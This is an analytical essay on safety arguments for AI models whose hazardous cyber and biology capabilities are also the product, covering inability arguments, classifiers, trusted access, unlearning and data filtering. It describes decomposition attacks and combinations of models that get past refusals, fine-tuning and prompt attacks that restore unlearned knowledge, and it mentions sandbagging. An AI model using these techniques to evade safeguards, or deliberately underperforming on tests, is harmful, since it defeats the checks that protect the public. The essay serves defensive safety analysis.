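# Safety arguments when the hazardous capability is also the product

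## Safety cases and the argument from inability

AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI sell general-purpose models that write and run code, find flaws in software and answer research questions in biology. Customers pay for these abilities, but someone planning to break into a computer network or make a biological weapon would want them too. A developer that plans to release such a model therefore needs a reason to think the release is acceptably safe, and a way to present that reason so that others can check it. Engineers in older industries use a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

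Companies in the car, civil aviation, defence, nuclear, petrochemical, rail and healthcare industries already write safety cases, according to *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, a note from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models. The system's developer writes the case, and an evaluator, such as a regulator, decides whether it holds. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the practice to AI catastrophes by having the developer argue that the chance of the system causing a catastrophe over a fixed period of use is below an agreed limit, such as 0.1%.

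A known weakness of safety cases is that people who argue that a system is safe tend to overlook some dangers, and their readers may not notice the gap. Charles Haddon-Cave, who analysed the crash of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, proposed in 2009 that engineers write "risk cases" instead. Clymer and colleagues propose using both. Independent experts would write the case against the system, the developer would write the case for it, and the evaluator would consider the two as a court does.

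*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses a notation of claims, arguments and evidence for its worked example. The top claim, that the model cannot help cyberattackers, is too broad to prove directly. An argument either splits it into narrower claims or replaces it with a claim about something similar that a tester can measure. This repeats until the claims are narrow enough for evidence, such as a test score, to support them. Every split needs a further claim that the list of parts is complete, and every replacement needs one that the test resembles the real thing. The notation also includes "defeaters", which are known ways a step could fail.

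### Four kinds of argument

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments open to a developer into four kinds, and explain them with a robber and a diamond. Inability means the system could not cause the catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power, like a robber who is an infant and cannot walk yet. Control means the system could do the harm if it were free, but the restrictions around it prevent this, as if the robber were in jail. Trustworthiness corresponds to a robber who just doesn't steal. Deference means the assurance comes from AI advisers at least as credible as human evaluators, as if the head of the security service vouched for the diamond.

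In the analogy the AI is the robber. With misuse the robber is usually a customer, but the categories still fit. A filter that stops dangerous answers from reaching the user is a control measure. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests, however the user phrases them, supports a claim of trustworthiness. Both are safeguards, meaning measures that reduce the harm done with or by a model without making the underlying model less capable. The two arguments depend on these safeguards resisting jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do what they should prevent. Testers may spend far less effort looking for jailbreaks than all users combined will. A control argument also depends on the developer keeping the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) secure, since a thief could run a stolen copy without restrictions.

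Developers began with arguments from inability, as Clymer and colleagues had expected. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely next on control, then on trustworthiness, and on deference only when systems had grown too complex for people to judge.

### How an inability argument runs

The template by Goemans and colleagues, who worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the British institute, is for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking capabilities. The argument has a few steps, each open to a different objection.

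The developer starts with risk models. A risk model names an attacker, a way of doing harm and a target. One example is a person without technical expertise who uses the AI to discover and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. There are too many combinations to test, so the developer tests the attacks that require the least sophisticated abilities. An AI that cannot help with these is unlikely to help with harder ones. This works only for attacks that resemble past attacks. The developer has to watch for new kinds after release and be ready to take the AI offline. The template lists two defeaters here: harm may come faster than anyone can notice it, and a company has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product.

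The developer then needs proxy tasks to stand in for the real attack, which nobody can safely or lawfully test. For hacking, these are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. To set a pass mark, the developer needs to know how well people of different skill levels do on the same challenges using only internet search.

The pass mark gives a definite meaning to "uplift", which is how much a model increases a person's ability to cause harm, compared with what they could do without it. In the template, a model "cannot uplift" the non-expert if it cannot raise that person's performance to the level of the next tier up, a cybersecurity apprentice. Measured uplift depends on the baseline, and developers do not all use the same one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) measures help with biological weapons against the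 tools available in 2021. In one of its definitions, Anthropic compares with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. The same model could show a lot of uplift against the 2021 baseline and rather less against the 2023 one.

The developer then runs the evaluation. The model may attempt the tasks alone or with hints from an evaluator, or human volunteers may attempt them with the model's help. A low score is evidence of inability only if the testers tried hard to get a high one. They should give the model good prompts and tools such as a web browser, and fine-tune it (train it further) on examples of the task done well. They should also consider sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of this.

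If the model scores below the pass mark on the proxy tasks in every set-up, the argument is that it cannot lift the non-expert to the next tier, so this risk model is of no concern. If the same holds for the other risk models, there is no unacceptable danger from known kinds of attack. The weakest step is probably the one from proxy tasks to real attacks. An evaluator under pressure to release the model could pick challenges that it does badly on, and volunteers in a study do not have the motives or constraints of real criminals.

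Developers had good reasons to like the argument from inability. It doesn't depend on who the users are or whether filters work. Clymer and colleagues' standard is that a model must be too weak to be dangerous even if its developer published it with every restriction removed. A developer that can meet this standard has little reason to worry about jailbreaks or even theft. Companies were also already running the capability tests that supply the evidence. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that until then its "models' own limitations" had given it confidence that they were safe to deploy.

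Clymer and colleagues rated arguments from capability tests strong on practicality and on the confidence they can give, but weak on scalability, meaning how far they extend to more powerful systems. They reasoned that a system able to do half of the economy's cognitive work would very likely also be able to do some of the dangerous things on the list.

### How the argument lapsed

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's own policy calls for stronger safeguards. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a model got stronger protections if it had reached a threshold or if the company had not yet shown that it was far enough below one. Doubt was therefore enough to end the inability argument, and doubt grows as test scores rise. The AI Security Institute had made the same point about its template, saying that as a model nears a threshold, developers become less sure that the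 tests capture the real danger and that the threshold is in the right place.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the last of Anthropic's leading models to be released under the argument from inability. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company judged it sufficiently far below the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while noting some improvement on related tasks. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, did clearly better on some of these tasks, and some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. Although Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous, it could no longer rule this out, so it switched on stronger protections as a precaution. These included classifiers, which are separate AI systems that judge whether a request or answer is dangerous and can block it.

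OpenAI reached the same point two months later. ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run code for its user, was the company's first product with a "High" rating for biological risk, as Fortune (2025) reported. High means that the model can give meaningful help to novices, people with only a basic relevant background, in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), dated 17 July, states that the company had no definitive evidence of this, and its results were mixed. On questions about fixing faulty laboratory protocols, the model scored below the median expert's 42%. On a test of hands-on knowledge that is rarely written down, it outscored at least four in five PhD experts. Seven biosecurity experts spent three to five hours each with a version built not to refuse. They saw substantial uplift for graduate students with laboratory experience,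 but also errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

OpenAI explained the decision by saying that recent gains each looked minor but could together push a model past the threshold. That seems right, and it is a problem for inability arguments made release by release, because a model can cross the threshold even if every release is only slightly better than the last.

OpenAI's ratings for cybersecurity followed the same course a little later. In November 2025 it still rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, below High, but expected its models to reach that level soon. GPT-5.3-Codex became the first to get the rating, on 5 February 2026. A model counts as High in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that keep cyberattacks from growing in scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*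 (2026) describes three tests, each with its own threshold: professional capture-the-flag challenges, a set of real flaws in web applications, and multi-step attacks on a simulated network. Every earlier model had fallen short on at least one. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, though it only matched its predecessor on the capture-the-flag challenges and scored 90% against its predecessor's 87% on the web application flaws.

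OpenAI regarded passing the tests as necessary but not sufficient for the High rating, since the simulated networks had no defenders who might notice and interrupt an attack. A developer whose model passed could therefore lose the argument from inability without having proved that the model was capable. For some months, developers in this position treated their models as dangerous because they could not show otherwise.

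On 7 April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws, citing its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview as evidence. Anthropic asserted this ability outright, rather than saying that it could not rule it out. It withheld the model from the public but gave selected technology and security firms access through Project Glasswing so that they could strengthen their defences (Nolan, 2026).

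Within five months, OpenAI could also no longer argue that its models fell short of its top rating, "Critical". A model reaches that rating in cybersecurity if, for instance, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule this out for a coming model, Astra. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra broadly on 3 September, and its *Safety overview* (2026) states that the model meets the Critical threshold. Less than seventeen months earlier, OpenAI's framework had credited its models' limitations for their safety.

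### Anthropic's two weapons thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 8 July 2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, known kinds of weapon that could do catastrophic damage. The higher one concerns new weapons with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. A model crosses it if it can replace the rare experts whose scarcity is now the main obstacle, so that a well-funded team, with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, could use it to do the whole job from design to release without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

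Earlier versions of the policy attached a fixed list of controls to each level of danger. Anthropic found such lists too rigid for future models, and now describes the argument a developer should be able to make. At the lower threshold, the developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, whether they use the product or steal the weights. At the higher threshold, the argument has to cover well-resourced groups too. Anthropic presents these as recommendations for the whole industry and does not promise to meet them if its competitors don't. It does commit to publishing regular reports on residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place.

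### One model, two products

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two configurations at the same price. Claude Fable 5 went to everyone, with classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor. When a classifier is triggered, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic tuned the classifiers to be cautious and expected them to catch some harmless requests, but more than 95% of early sessions never triggered them. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted. It went first to the Project Glasswing partners, without the cybersecurity restrictions, and Anthropic planned to give a small number of biology researchers a version without the biology and chemistry restrictions. In the announcement Anthropic said that models of this class pose a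 substantial risk of uplift to malicious actors, meaning help toward serious harm that they could not get from other sources such as search engines.

Capability tests of the underlying model cannot distinguish these two products. If Fable 5 is safe enough for the public while Mythos 5 is not, the difference must lie in the safeguards and the choice of customers. A control argument still depends on inability, but now it is the attacker who must be unable to get past the restrictions. That is harder to measure than a model's performance on a fixed set of challenges, because attackers learn and share what they find.

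## When a dangerous capability cannot be separated from a useful one

A restriction that withstands attackers is useful only if the developer can draw it in the right place. A dual-use capability serves both legitimate and harmful purposes, and these can overlap a little or a lot. Vaccine makers need to grow viruses and accountants don't, so a safeguard that blocks help with growing viruses could make a product for vaccine makers worthless without making one for accountants any less useful.

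### Three degrees of inseparability

Suppose the same model can do a harmful task and a useful one. A safeguard separates them if it stops people from completing the harmful task while the useful one still goes about as well as before. Every safeguard acts on something specific, such as the model's weights, the text of a request or what the developer knows about the customer. If the two tasks do not differ in that respect, the safeguard has to treat them alike and cannot separate them.

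| Degree | How the harmful and useful tasks differ | What a safeguard can act on |
|---|---|---|
| First | They need different knowledge | The model, by removing the dangerous knowledge |
| Second | They need the same knowledge, but the requests differ | Requests and answers, through refusals or classifiers |
| Third | Request and answer are identical, and only the user's purpose differs | The user and the setting, by checking identities, monitoring use or limiting what the user receives |

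When the dangerous capability and the useful one rely on different knowledge, a developer can leave the dangerous knowledge out of the training data or try unlearning, which means changing a trained model to remove specific knowledge or abilities. A model without virology can still prepare tax returns. But whether this works depends on the customers. A company that sells one general model to everybody has virologists as well as accountants among its customers, and removing virology makes the model less useful to the virologists.

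When harmful and useful tasks rely on the same knowledge but the requests differ, the developer has to leave the knowledge in the model and filter requests and responses. Kale and Harris (2026), in *ConceptGuard*, assembled 2,583 pairs of harmful and benign uses of the same concept, covering 68 concepts such as cybersecurity and disinformation. An AI model wrote each benign use by recasting the harmful one. The two uses are therefore worded differently, so a classifier has a difference to detect. The four unlearning methods they tried separated the two uses poorly, which is unsurprising when both draw on the same knowledge.

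A classifier that has only the text of a request to go on can't tell harmful uses from honest ones when they differ only in purpose. If 10,000 people send a model the same request and one of them is planning an attack, the classifier must let all 10,000 through or block them all. More training won't help, because the text contains no difference to learn. The developer has to weigh the harm of answering against the benefit. Let *p* be the share of senders who mean harm, *h* the average harm that answering one of them adds to what they could have done anyway, and *b* the benefit of answering an honest sender. Blocking is better when *p* × *h* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *b*. With one attacker in 10,000, *h* has to be more than about 10,000 times *b* for blocking to be better. That probably isn't true of most questions about software, but it could be true of some questions about pathogens.

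A developer who finds neither choice acceptable needs information from outside the text. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) makes this the basis of the company's policy on security work. It argues that because the abilities are inherently dual-use, the risk also depends on the user, the trust signals around that user and the level of access. Persuasion raises the same difficulty, since a charity and a fraudster may want much the same letter.

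The difficulty of separating dangerous requests from useful ones can vary within a topic, because attackers choose their own words. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) warns that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. A classifier that catches careless attackers by their wording may miss a careful one who has copied the wording of an honest scientist.

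### Finding a flaw, fixing it and exploiting it

If a bank's engineer and a thief both give a model the bank's code and ask where the security flaws are, they get the same answer. Training does not separate the two uses. Security Point Break (2026) reported Anthropic's finding that the improvements that made Claude Mythos Preview better at finding and fixing flaws also made it better at exploiting them.

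Once a software flaw is known, a classifier can distinguish an engineer's request for a patch, which repairs the flaw, from a thief's request for an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in. But some honest people also need exploits, such as penetration testers, who break into their clients' systems with permission to show where the defences are weak. Their requests can look exactly like the thief's. Anthropic acknowledges that only context, meaning who is doing the work and under what authorisation, separates the legitimate case from the harmful one.

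A patch gives attackers some help because it shows what was wrong with the old version. Given only a published flaw and its patch, Mythos Preview built working exploits that gave an attacker greater control of Linux systems. According to The Hacker News (2026), each took under a day and cost a few thousand dollars or less in computing. Publishing a patch can therefore briefly make users who have not yet installed it less safe.

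Anthropic's published rules for Claude Fable 5 sort security work into four classes:

- **Prohibited use** covers work such as writing ransomware, sabotaging power or water systems and hiding from security software. The company concedes that defenders regularly do some of the things on this list, but thinks the list as a whole offers attackers far more than defenders.
- **High-risk dual use** includes penetration testing and writing exploits. Anthropic intends to block this work until it has better ways of limiting access to people it knows to be legitimate.
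- **Low-risk dual use** includes scanning publicly accessible systems and finding flaws that other models can already find. Anthropic means to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction as a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that it deliberately sets the classifier to block.
- **Benign use** includes debugging, installing patches and studying how a piece of malware works.

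Finding flaws appears in two of these classes. The classifiers should let Fable 5 find flaws that many widely available models could find, and stop it from finding those that normally take a top expert. Anthropic cannot tell the bank's engineer from the thief by their question, so it considers how much the answer would add to what either could get elsewhere. That is a reasonable substitute, but it has the awkward result that Fable 5 is not allowed to report the flaws defenders are least likely to find on their own.

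Another approach is to restrict what the user receives. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes the risk as highest when users have direct access to the model and can try to steer it. The company considers the risk much lower when users can receive only a patch or a security alert. A malicious user could still study the patch, but could not ask the model for anything else.

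### Vaccines, venom and viral shells

Anthropic's examples from biology are live vaccines and captopril. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen that the vaccine protects against. A question about how to grow it could come from a vaccine plant or from someone making a weapon, and a correct answer would help either. But vaccine makers generally want a weakened strain, so a request for help making a pathogen more dangerous would stand out. A classifier could therefore tell the two projects apart from some requests but not from others.

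When a dangerous capability cannot be separated from a useful one, the risk is hard to filter out, but it may still be small. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. A poisoner could have asked for help with the same first step. But a venom toxin does not spread from person to person, so the worst outcome is far smaller than with a pathogen. This makes *h* low in the formula above, and a developer could reasonably answer even if it had no idea who was asking.

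In gene therapy, safeguards may be able to separate useful requests from dangerous ones only some of the time. Many gene therapies use the protein shell of a virus, without the virus's own genes, to carry a working gene into a patient's cells. Researchers who redesign these shells want to predict whether an altered version will still assemble properly. The same skill would help someone alter a dangerous virus. Unlearning is poorly suited to this problem because the same principles govern assembly in both cases. A classifier might do better if the request shows which virus is involved, because therapies mostly rely on viruses that cause little or no disease. That clue would be missing if the user described only the forces between proteins.

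Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse could be catastrophic. A less capable model answered the blocked queries instead. On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced a retrained classifier that reduced these fallbacks by about 85% in its tests, mostly for everyday health questions, education and clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic admitted that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The better classifier let Fable 5 answer questions whose wording shows that they are harmless. For the rest, Anthropic is relying on trusted access, in which it checks users' identity and purpose before giving them abilities that it withholds from the public.

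### The mathematician who can break codes

Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that researchers at both companies had found flaws in cryptographic methods now used on the internet. Each company made its discoveries independently while testing models it had not yet released. The flaws are in the mathematics itself and were there from the start. They do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers. The companies do not consider the flaws an immediate threat to the public.

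The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. Both plan to move their systems to the post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027, several years sooner than they had planned.

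It is hard to see how a developer could sell a model that is excellent at mathematics but bad at breaking encryption. Much of cryptography depends on problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from their product is extremely slow with the methods that ordinary computers use. Attacking such a system means finding a faster method, and people look for one using the same number theory, algebra and algorithm design that they use on other problems. An unlearning method could perhaps make a model forget how particular encryption systems work, but the user could then describe the system in the prompt, or pose the underlying mathematical problem without mentioning cryptography. To prevent that, the developer would have to remove the model's ability to find new mathematics, and would lose the mathematicians who pay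 for that ability.

Knowing the user's purpose is not enough to establish safety either. Cryptographers attack their own systems because, according to the two companies, people come to trust a system when it survives repeated attempts to break it. But if an honest cryptographer breaks a system and publishes the method, any criminal who can follow the paper can use it. The developer mainly needs to know that a penetration tester is honest, but with cryptanalysis it must also consider what an honest person will do with the result. The important safeguard is therefore control over disclosure.

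Anthropic had made the opposite choice about disclosure a few months earlier. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that Anthropic's researchers found using Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, and the other works on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in production, so the company could describe them openly. The December case involved the same sort of ability, but the weakness was in mathematics that already protected the internet.

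There is also an argument for wanting models to be good at breaking ciphers. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quoted in July, thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to learn this, since the world is replacing its old algorithms and can still test the new ones. In the best case, Green expected real confidence in the mathematical problems that survive, but he recognised that this depends on AI not breaking all of them.

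Both companies are now adding safeguards to keep their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, but they have not explained how these will work. A classifier could presumably recognise a request to break a named cipher, but a request to solve the cipher's underlying equation would be much harder to catch.

### Splitting a harmful project into harmless parts

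An attacker can get help from AI models with a harmful project by splitting it into parts that each look harmless, asking for help with each part separately and putting the results together. Researchers call this decomposition. A burglar could do the same by asking a locksmith how a certain lock works, a neighbour when the family goes on holiday and a rental firm for a van, and none of them would have much reason to refuse.

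In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt paired a capable model that refused harmful requests with a weaker model that was more willing to comply. The capable model did the difficult but harmless parts of a task, and the weaker one did the easy but harmful parts. Together they produced vulnerable code and hacking scripts much more often than either did alone. In *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (2024), David Glukhov and colleagues studied an attacker who asks a series of innocuous questions and infers the forbidden answer from the replies. They showed that limiting what an attacker can infer this way also makes the model less useful to everyone else.

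For the later paper *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), Davis Brown and colleagues collected questions that leading models consistently refused and that were too difficult for weaker, freely available models. Decomposing these questions into smaller requests still helped the attacker. Brown and colleagues suggested tracking each user's requests over time, since the harmful pattern may be visible only across many of them. An attacker can respond by spreading the requests over several accounts or companies.

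Decomposition splits a project that a classifier would have blocked into questions that honest people ask every day. But someone has to know how to divide the project, notice when an answer is wrong and fit the pieces together, and beginners are least able to do this. Anthropic similarly counts a jailbreak as less useful to an attacker if the attacker needs expertise to tell the good outputs from the bad. This need for expertise will probably become less of a barrier, because models without restrictions can do some of the dividing and assembling, and they keep improving.

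### How narrow the dangerous part may be

The problem may be less severe than these examples suggest. An attacker needs every essential step of a project to work, so blocking one may be enough to stop it. If a few steps are essential, difficult and easy to recognise, a developer can block those and leave nearly everything else available. Splitting the project into smaller tasks does not get around this if one of the tasks is still recognisably dangerous or still too hard for any other model.

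Fable 5 is a fair test of the idea, since its rules allow much flaw finding but not the writing of exploits. Its classifiers do not trigger in most sessions, but when they do trigger on offensive security tasks, Fable makes effectively no progress, according to the security company MindFort's account of Anthropic's evaluations. One reported way around the safeguards also exposed little capability that other models lacked. Anthropic found that many less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit in the report.

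The safeguards also reduce performance on harmless work. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September 2026, are again the same underlying model, but Mythos lacks some of Fable's safeguards. TechSpot reported that Fable scored 55.8% and Mythos 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming work done by typing commands. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, attributed the 5.1-point gap to cybersecurity safeguards interfering with tasks that had no security content. Most customers would probably accept losing about a twelfth of the score, but the loss fell on ordinary programming, so the safeguards did not affect only dangerous tasks.

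An average also doesn't show how unevenly the classifiers affect users. They may block most of a day's work for a penetration tester or a virologist, even if hardly anyone else notices them. The case for blocking only the dangerous capability is fairly good in software, where a request for an exploit is distinct from other requests and many defenders can work without one. It is weaker in biology, where Anthropic still blocks professional research, and weakest in mathematics, where the hardest step in an attack may be proving a theorem.

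Anthropic and OpenAI have both turned to selective access for users whose work their general restrictions would block. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) invited organisations doing beneficial security or biomedical work to apply for Mythos. OpenAI planned at first to limit Astra's most powerful security abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Some requests remain off limits even to users whose purpose the developer has checked. OpenAI, for example, does not let its trusted security customers use its models to steal data, create malware or run destructive tests.

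## Removing dangerous knowledge from a model

Selective access leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model and controls who can reach it. A developer could instead remove the knowledge for everyone. The developer could then make the argument from inability again, at least for the subject removed, so jailbreaks and theft would be little cause for worry.

The argument needs four premises:

1. The developer can identify the dangerous knowledge.
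2. The developer can get it out of the model, or keep it out from the start.
3. Nobody can easily put it back.
4. The model that remains is still worth paying for.

A developer can often strengthen one premise by weakening another. If it removes all knowledge of virology from a model, it can be fairly sure that it has removed the dangerous part, but virologists won't buy the model.

### Deciding what to remove

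A developer who wants to remove dangerous knowledge from a model needs examples of that knowledge and a test to check that it is gone. Both are hard to publish safely, because a good list of dangerous facts would help attackers. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *The WMDP Benchmark* by testing for knowledge that is close to the dangerous kind. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, about things an attacker would need to learn first or would use as one component of a weapon. For example, research on enhancing existing pathogens is a step towards designing new ones, so a model with no knowledge of enhancement should also lack much of the knowledge needed for design. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at least two experts from different organisations checked each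 one, and the set cost more than $200,000.

Some evidence suggests that the proxy works. While writing the benchmark, Li and colleagues set aside 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about as well on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning, so removing the neighbouring knowledge had also removed some of the more dangerous knowledge.

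A model that scores low on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help an attacker. A high score is weaker evidence that the model could help, since it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. The test therefore suits an inability argument, which depends on low scores. But the scores can mislead. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. They dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone.

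Identifying dangerous knowledge is harder in cybersecurity. Li and colleagues chose mainly offensive topics, but warned that removing security knowledge may harm defenders as much as attackers. In chemistry, they wrote questions to measure the hazard but did not try unlearning because they were unsure its benefits would justify the damage to the model's general abilities.

### How RMU works

Li and colleagues also published an unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). A language model processes text in layers, and each layer passes a long list of numbers, its activations, to the next. RMU trains the model further so that the activations at one chosen layer turn into noise when the text is dangerous and stay as they were otherwise.

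The developer supplies a "forget" set of dangerous text, such as selected biology papers, and a "retain" set of ordinary text. Training then adjusts the weights to make this quantity small:

*L* = ‖*a′* − *c* · *u*‖² + *α* ‖*a′* − *a*‖²

The first term averages over the forget set and the second over the retain set. *a′* stands for the activations of the model in training and *a* for those of the original model on the same text. The vector *u* is a random direction of length one, *c* is a large number that sets how far to push the activations, and *α* sets how much weight to give to preserving the model's other knowledge. Training to reduce both terms moves the activations for all dangerous text near the same meaningless point, while keeping those for ordinary text close to the original model's.

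The developer picks the random direction *u* once and uses it at every step. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) explains that picking a new random direction at each step would leave the activations roughly where they began, because each step would push them a different way.

The model card *Zephyr RMU* gives scores for Zephyr 7B, a model with seven billion parameters (weights), before and after the procedure:

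| Test | Before | After | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 63.7% | 31.2% | 25% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | 44.0% | 28.2% | 25% |
| MMLU, general knowledge in 57 subjects | 58.1% | 57.1% | 25% |
| MT-Bench, quality of conversation | 7.33 | 7.10 | n/a |

A one-point drop in average general knowledge can include much larger losses in some subjects. Li and colleagues broke the scores down by subject for an earlier version of the method, which pushed activations towards those of a novice instead of in a random direction. The model kept most of its college biology and computer science but did much worse on virology and computer security, losing even introductory material.

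The retain set explains part of this. Li and colleagues collected harmless biology and security texts for the model to retain, but found that training on them tended to restore the knowledge they were trying to remove. They used Wikipedia articles instead, so almost nothing in the training indicated which virology to keep. They published the unused texts, hoping a more precise method could use them.

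Unlearning can also change behaviour that has nothing to do with the forgotten subject. Dang and colleagues replaced the random direction with one that represents positive sentiment. Zephyr still lost its hazardous knowledge, but it classed 45% of negative film reviews as positive, up from 13%. With a random direction, which is very unlikely to line up with a concept like this, the figure rose only to 17%. Even so, a developer that applies unlearning to a finished product should probably repeat its other tests afterwards.

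### Hidden or erased

RMU teaches a model to produce noise when it processes dangerous text. The noise could hide the facts without removing them from the weights. In 2024, several groups of researchers found that much of the knowledge was still there.

*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal research note, reports that suppressing the noise in the unlearned Zephyr model made its answers coherent again. The model also regained most of its lost biology score and a smaller share of its lost cybersecurity score. Suppressing the noise did not recover all of the knowledge, so RMU had done more than hide it.

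In 2024, Deeb and Roger, and separately Łucki and colleagues, tested unlearning by trying to reverse it. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) summarizes both papers as showing that further training on a few examples can quickly recover the lost capability. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) found that training on harmless text, in this case public medical articles, could also bring harmful knowledge back. One explanation, which O'Brien and colleagues quote from earlier research, is that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities without changing the abilities themselves, so a little more training removes the wrapper.

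How much this matters depends on what the attacker can do to the model. All of these tests involve retraining the model or interfering with its internal workings, and an ordinary customer of a company that keeps its weights private can do neither. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* tests eight unlearning methods with prompts alone. RMU held up well, but simple changes to the prompt recovered much of the knowledge that another method, ELM, was meant to remove. Li and colleagues had found similar resistance to an automated search for jailbreaks. The search broke the original model in under 50 steps and got only gibberish from the unlearned one after 2,500, though they tried it on just two questions.

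Some companies let customers fine-tune a private model on the company's own servers. Li and colleagues proposed that the company in this case run the unlearning again after the customer's training and before anyone uses the model. This is reasonable as long as the company controls the weights, but someone who stole them would skip the step.

*Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, a later paper by Feng, Xu and colleagues, showed that some unlearning tests add substantial new information to the model. If a tester trains a model on biology papers and its score goes up, the model may have recovered old knowledge or may just have learned the subject again. For a safety argument, this difference matters less than how much retraining an attacker needs, since the attacker ends up with the same model either way. At best, unlearning could produce a model that needs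 as much retraining as one that never saw the material.

### Leaving the knowledge out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, the British AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained a series of 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (word fragments) each. They trained some models on all the data and others on a version with the dangerous material filtered out.

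The filter has two stages. An AI model first compiled a list of suspicious terms from about 24,000 biology papers. Documents containing fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, went straight into the training data. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, then screened the rest and removed those it classified as dangerous. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power that went into training the model. In the strictest version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and discarded every document containing two or more of the terms, which was about 8% of the main training data.

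They then tried to add the missing knowledge to the filtered models by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The models remained substantially resistant throughout. Previous protections, which developers added after the main training, had consistently failed within several hundred steps. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text also undid one of those protections but did not affect the filtered models.

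This is the best evidence so far that removed knowledge can stay removed, but each attack used about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and a well-funded group could use many times more. A developer citing the result can claim that restoring the knowledge takes at least that much computing, plus the work of assembling the texts, but not that nobody could do it.

O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects when they tested 53 non-biology subjects and high-school and college biology. They left out virology and medical genomics because these overlap so much with the filtered material. The result suggests that filtering wouldn't make a model less useful to an accountant or a biology teacher, but it doesn't show how useful the model would remain to a virologist. The models were also modest to begin with, since O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered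 version reached 50% on the WMDP biology questions.

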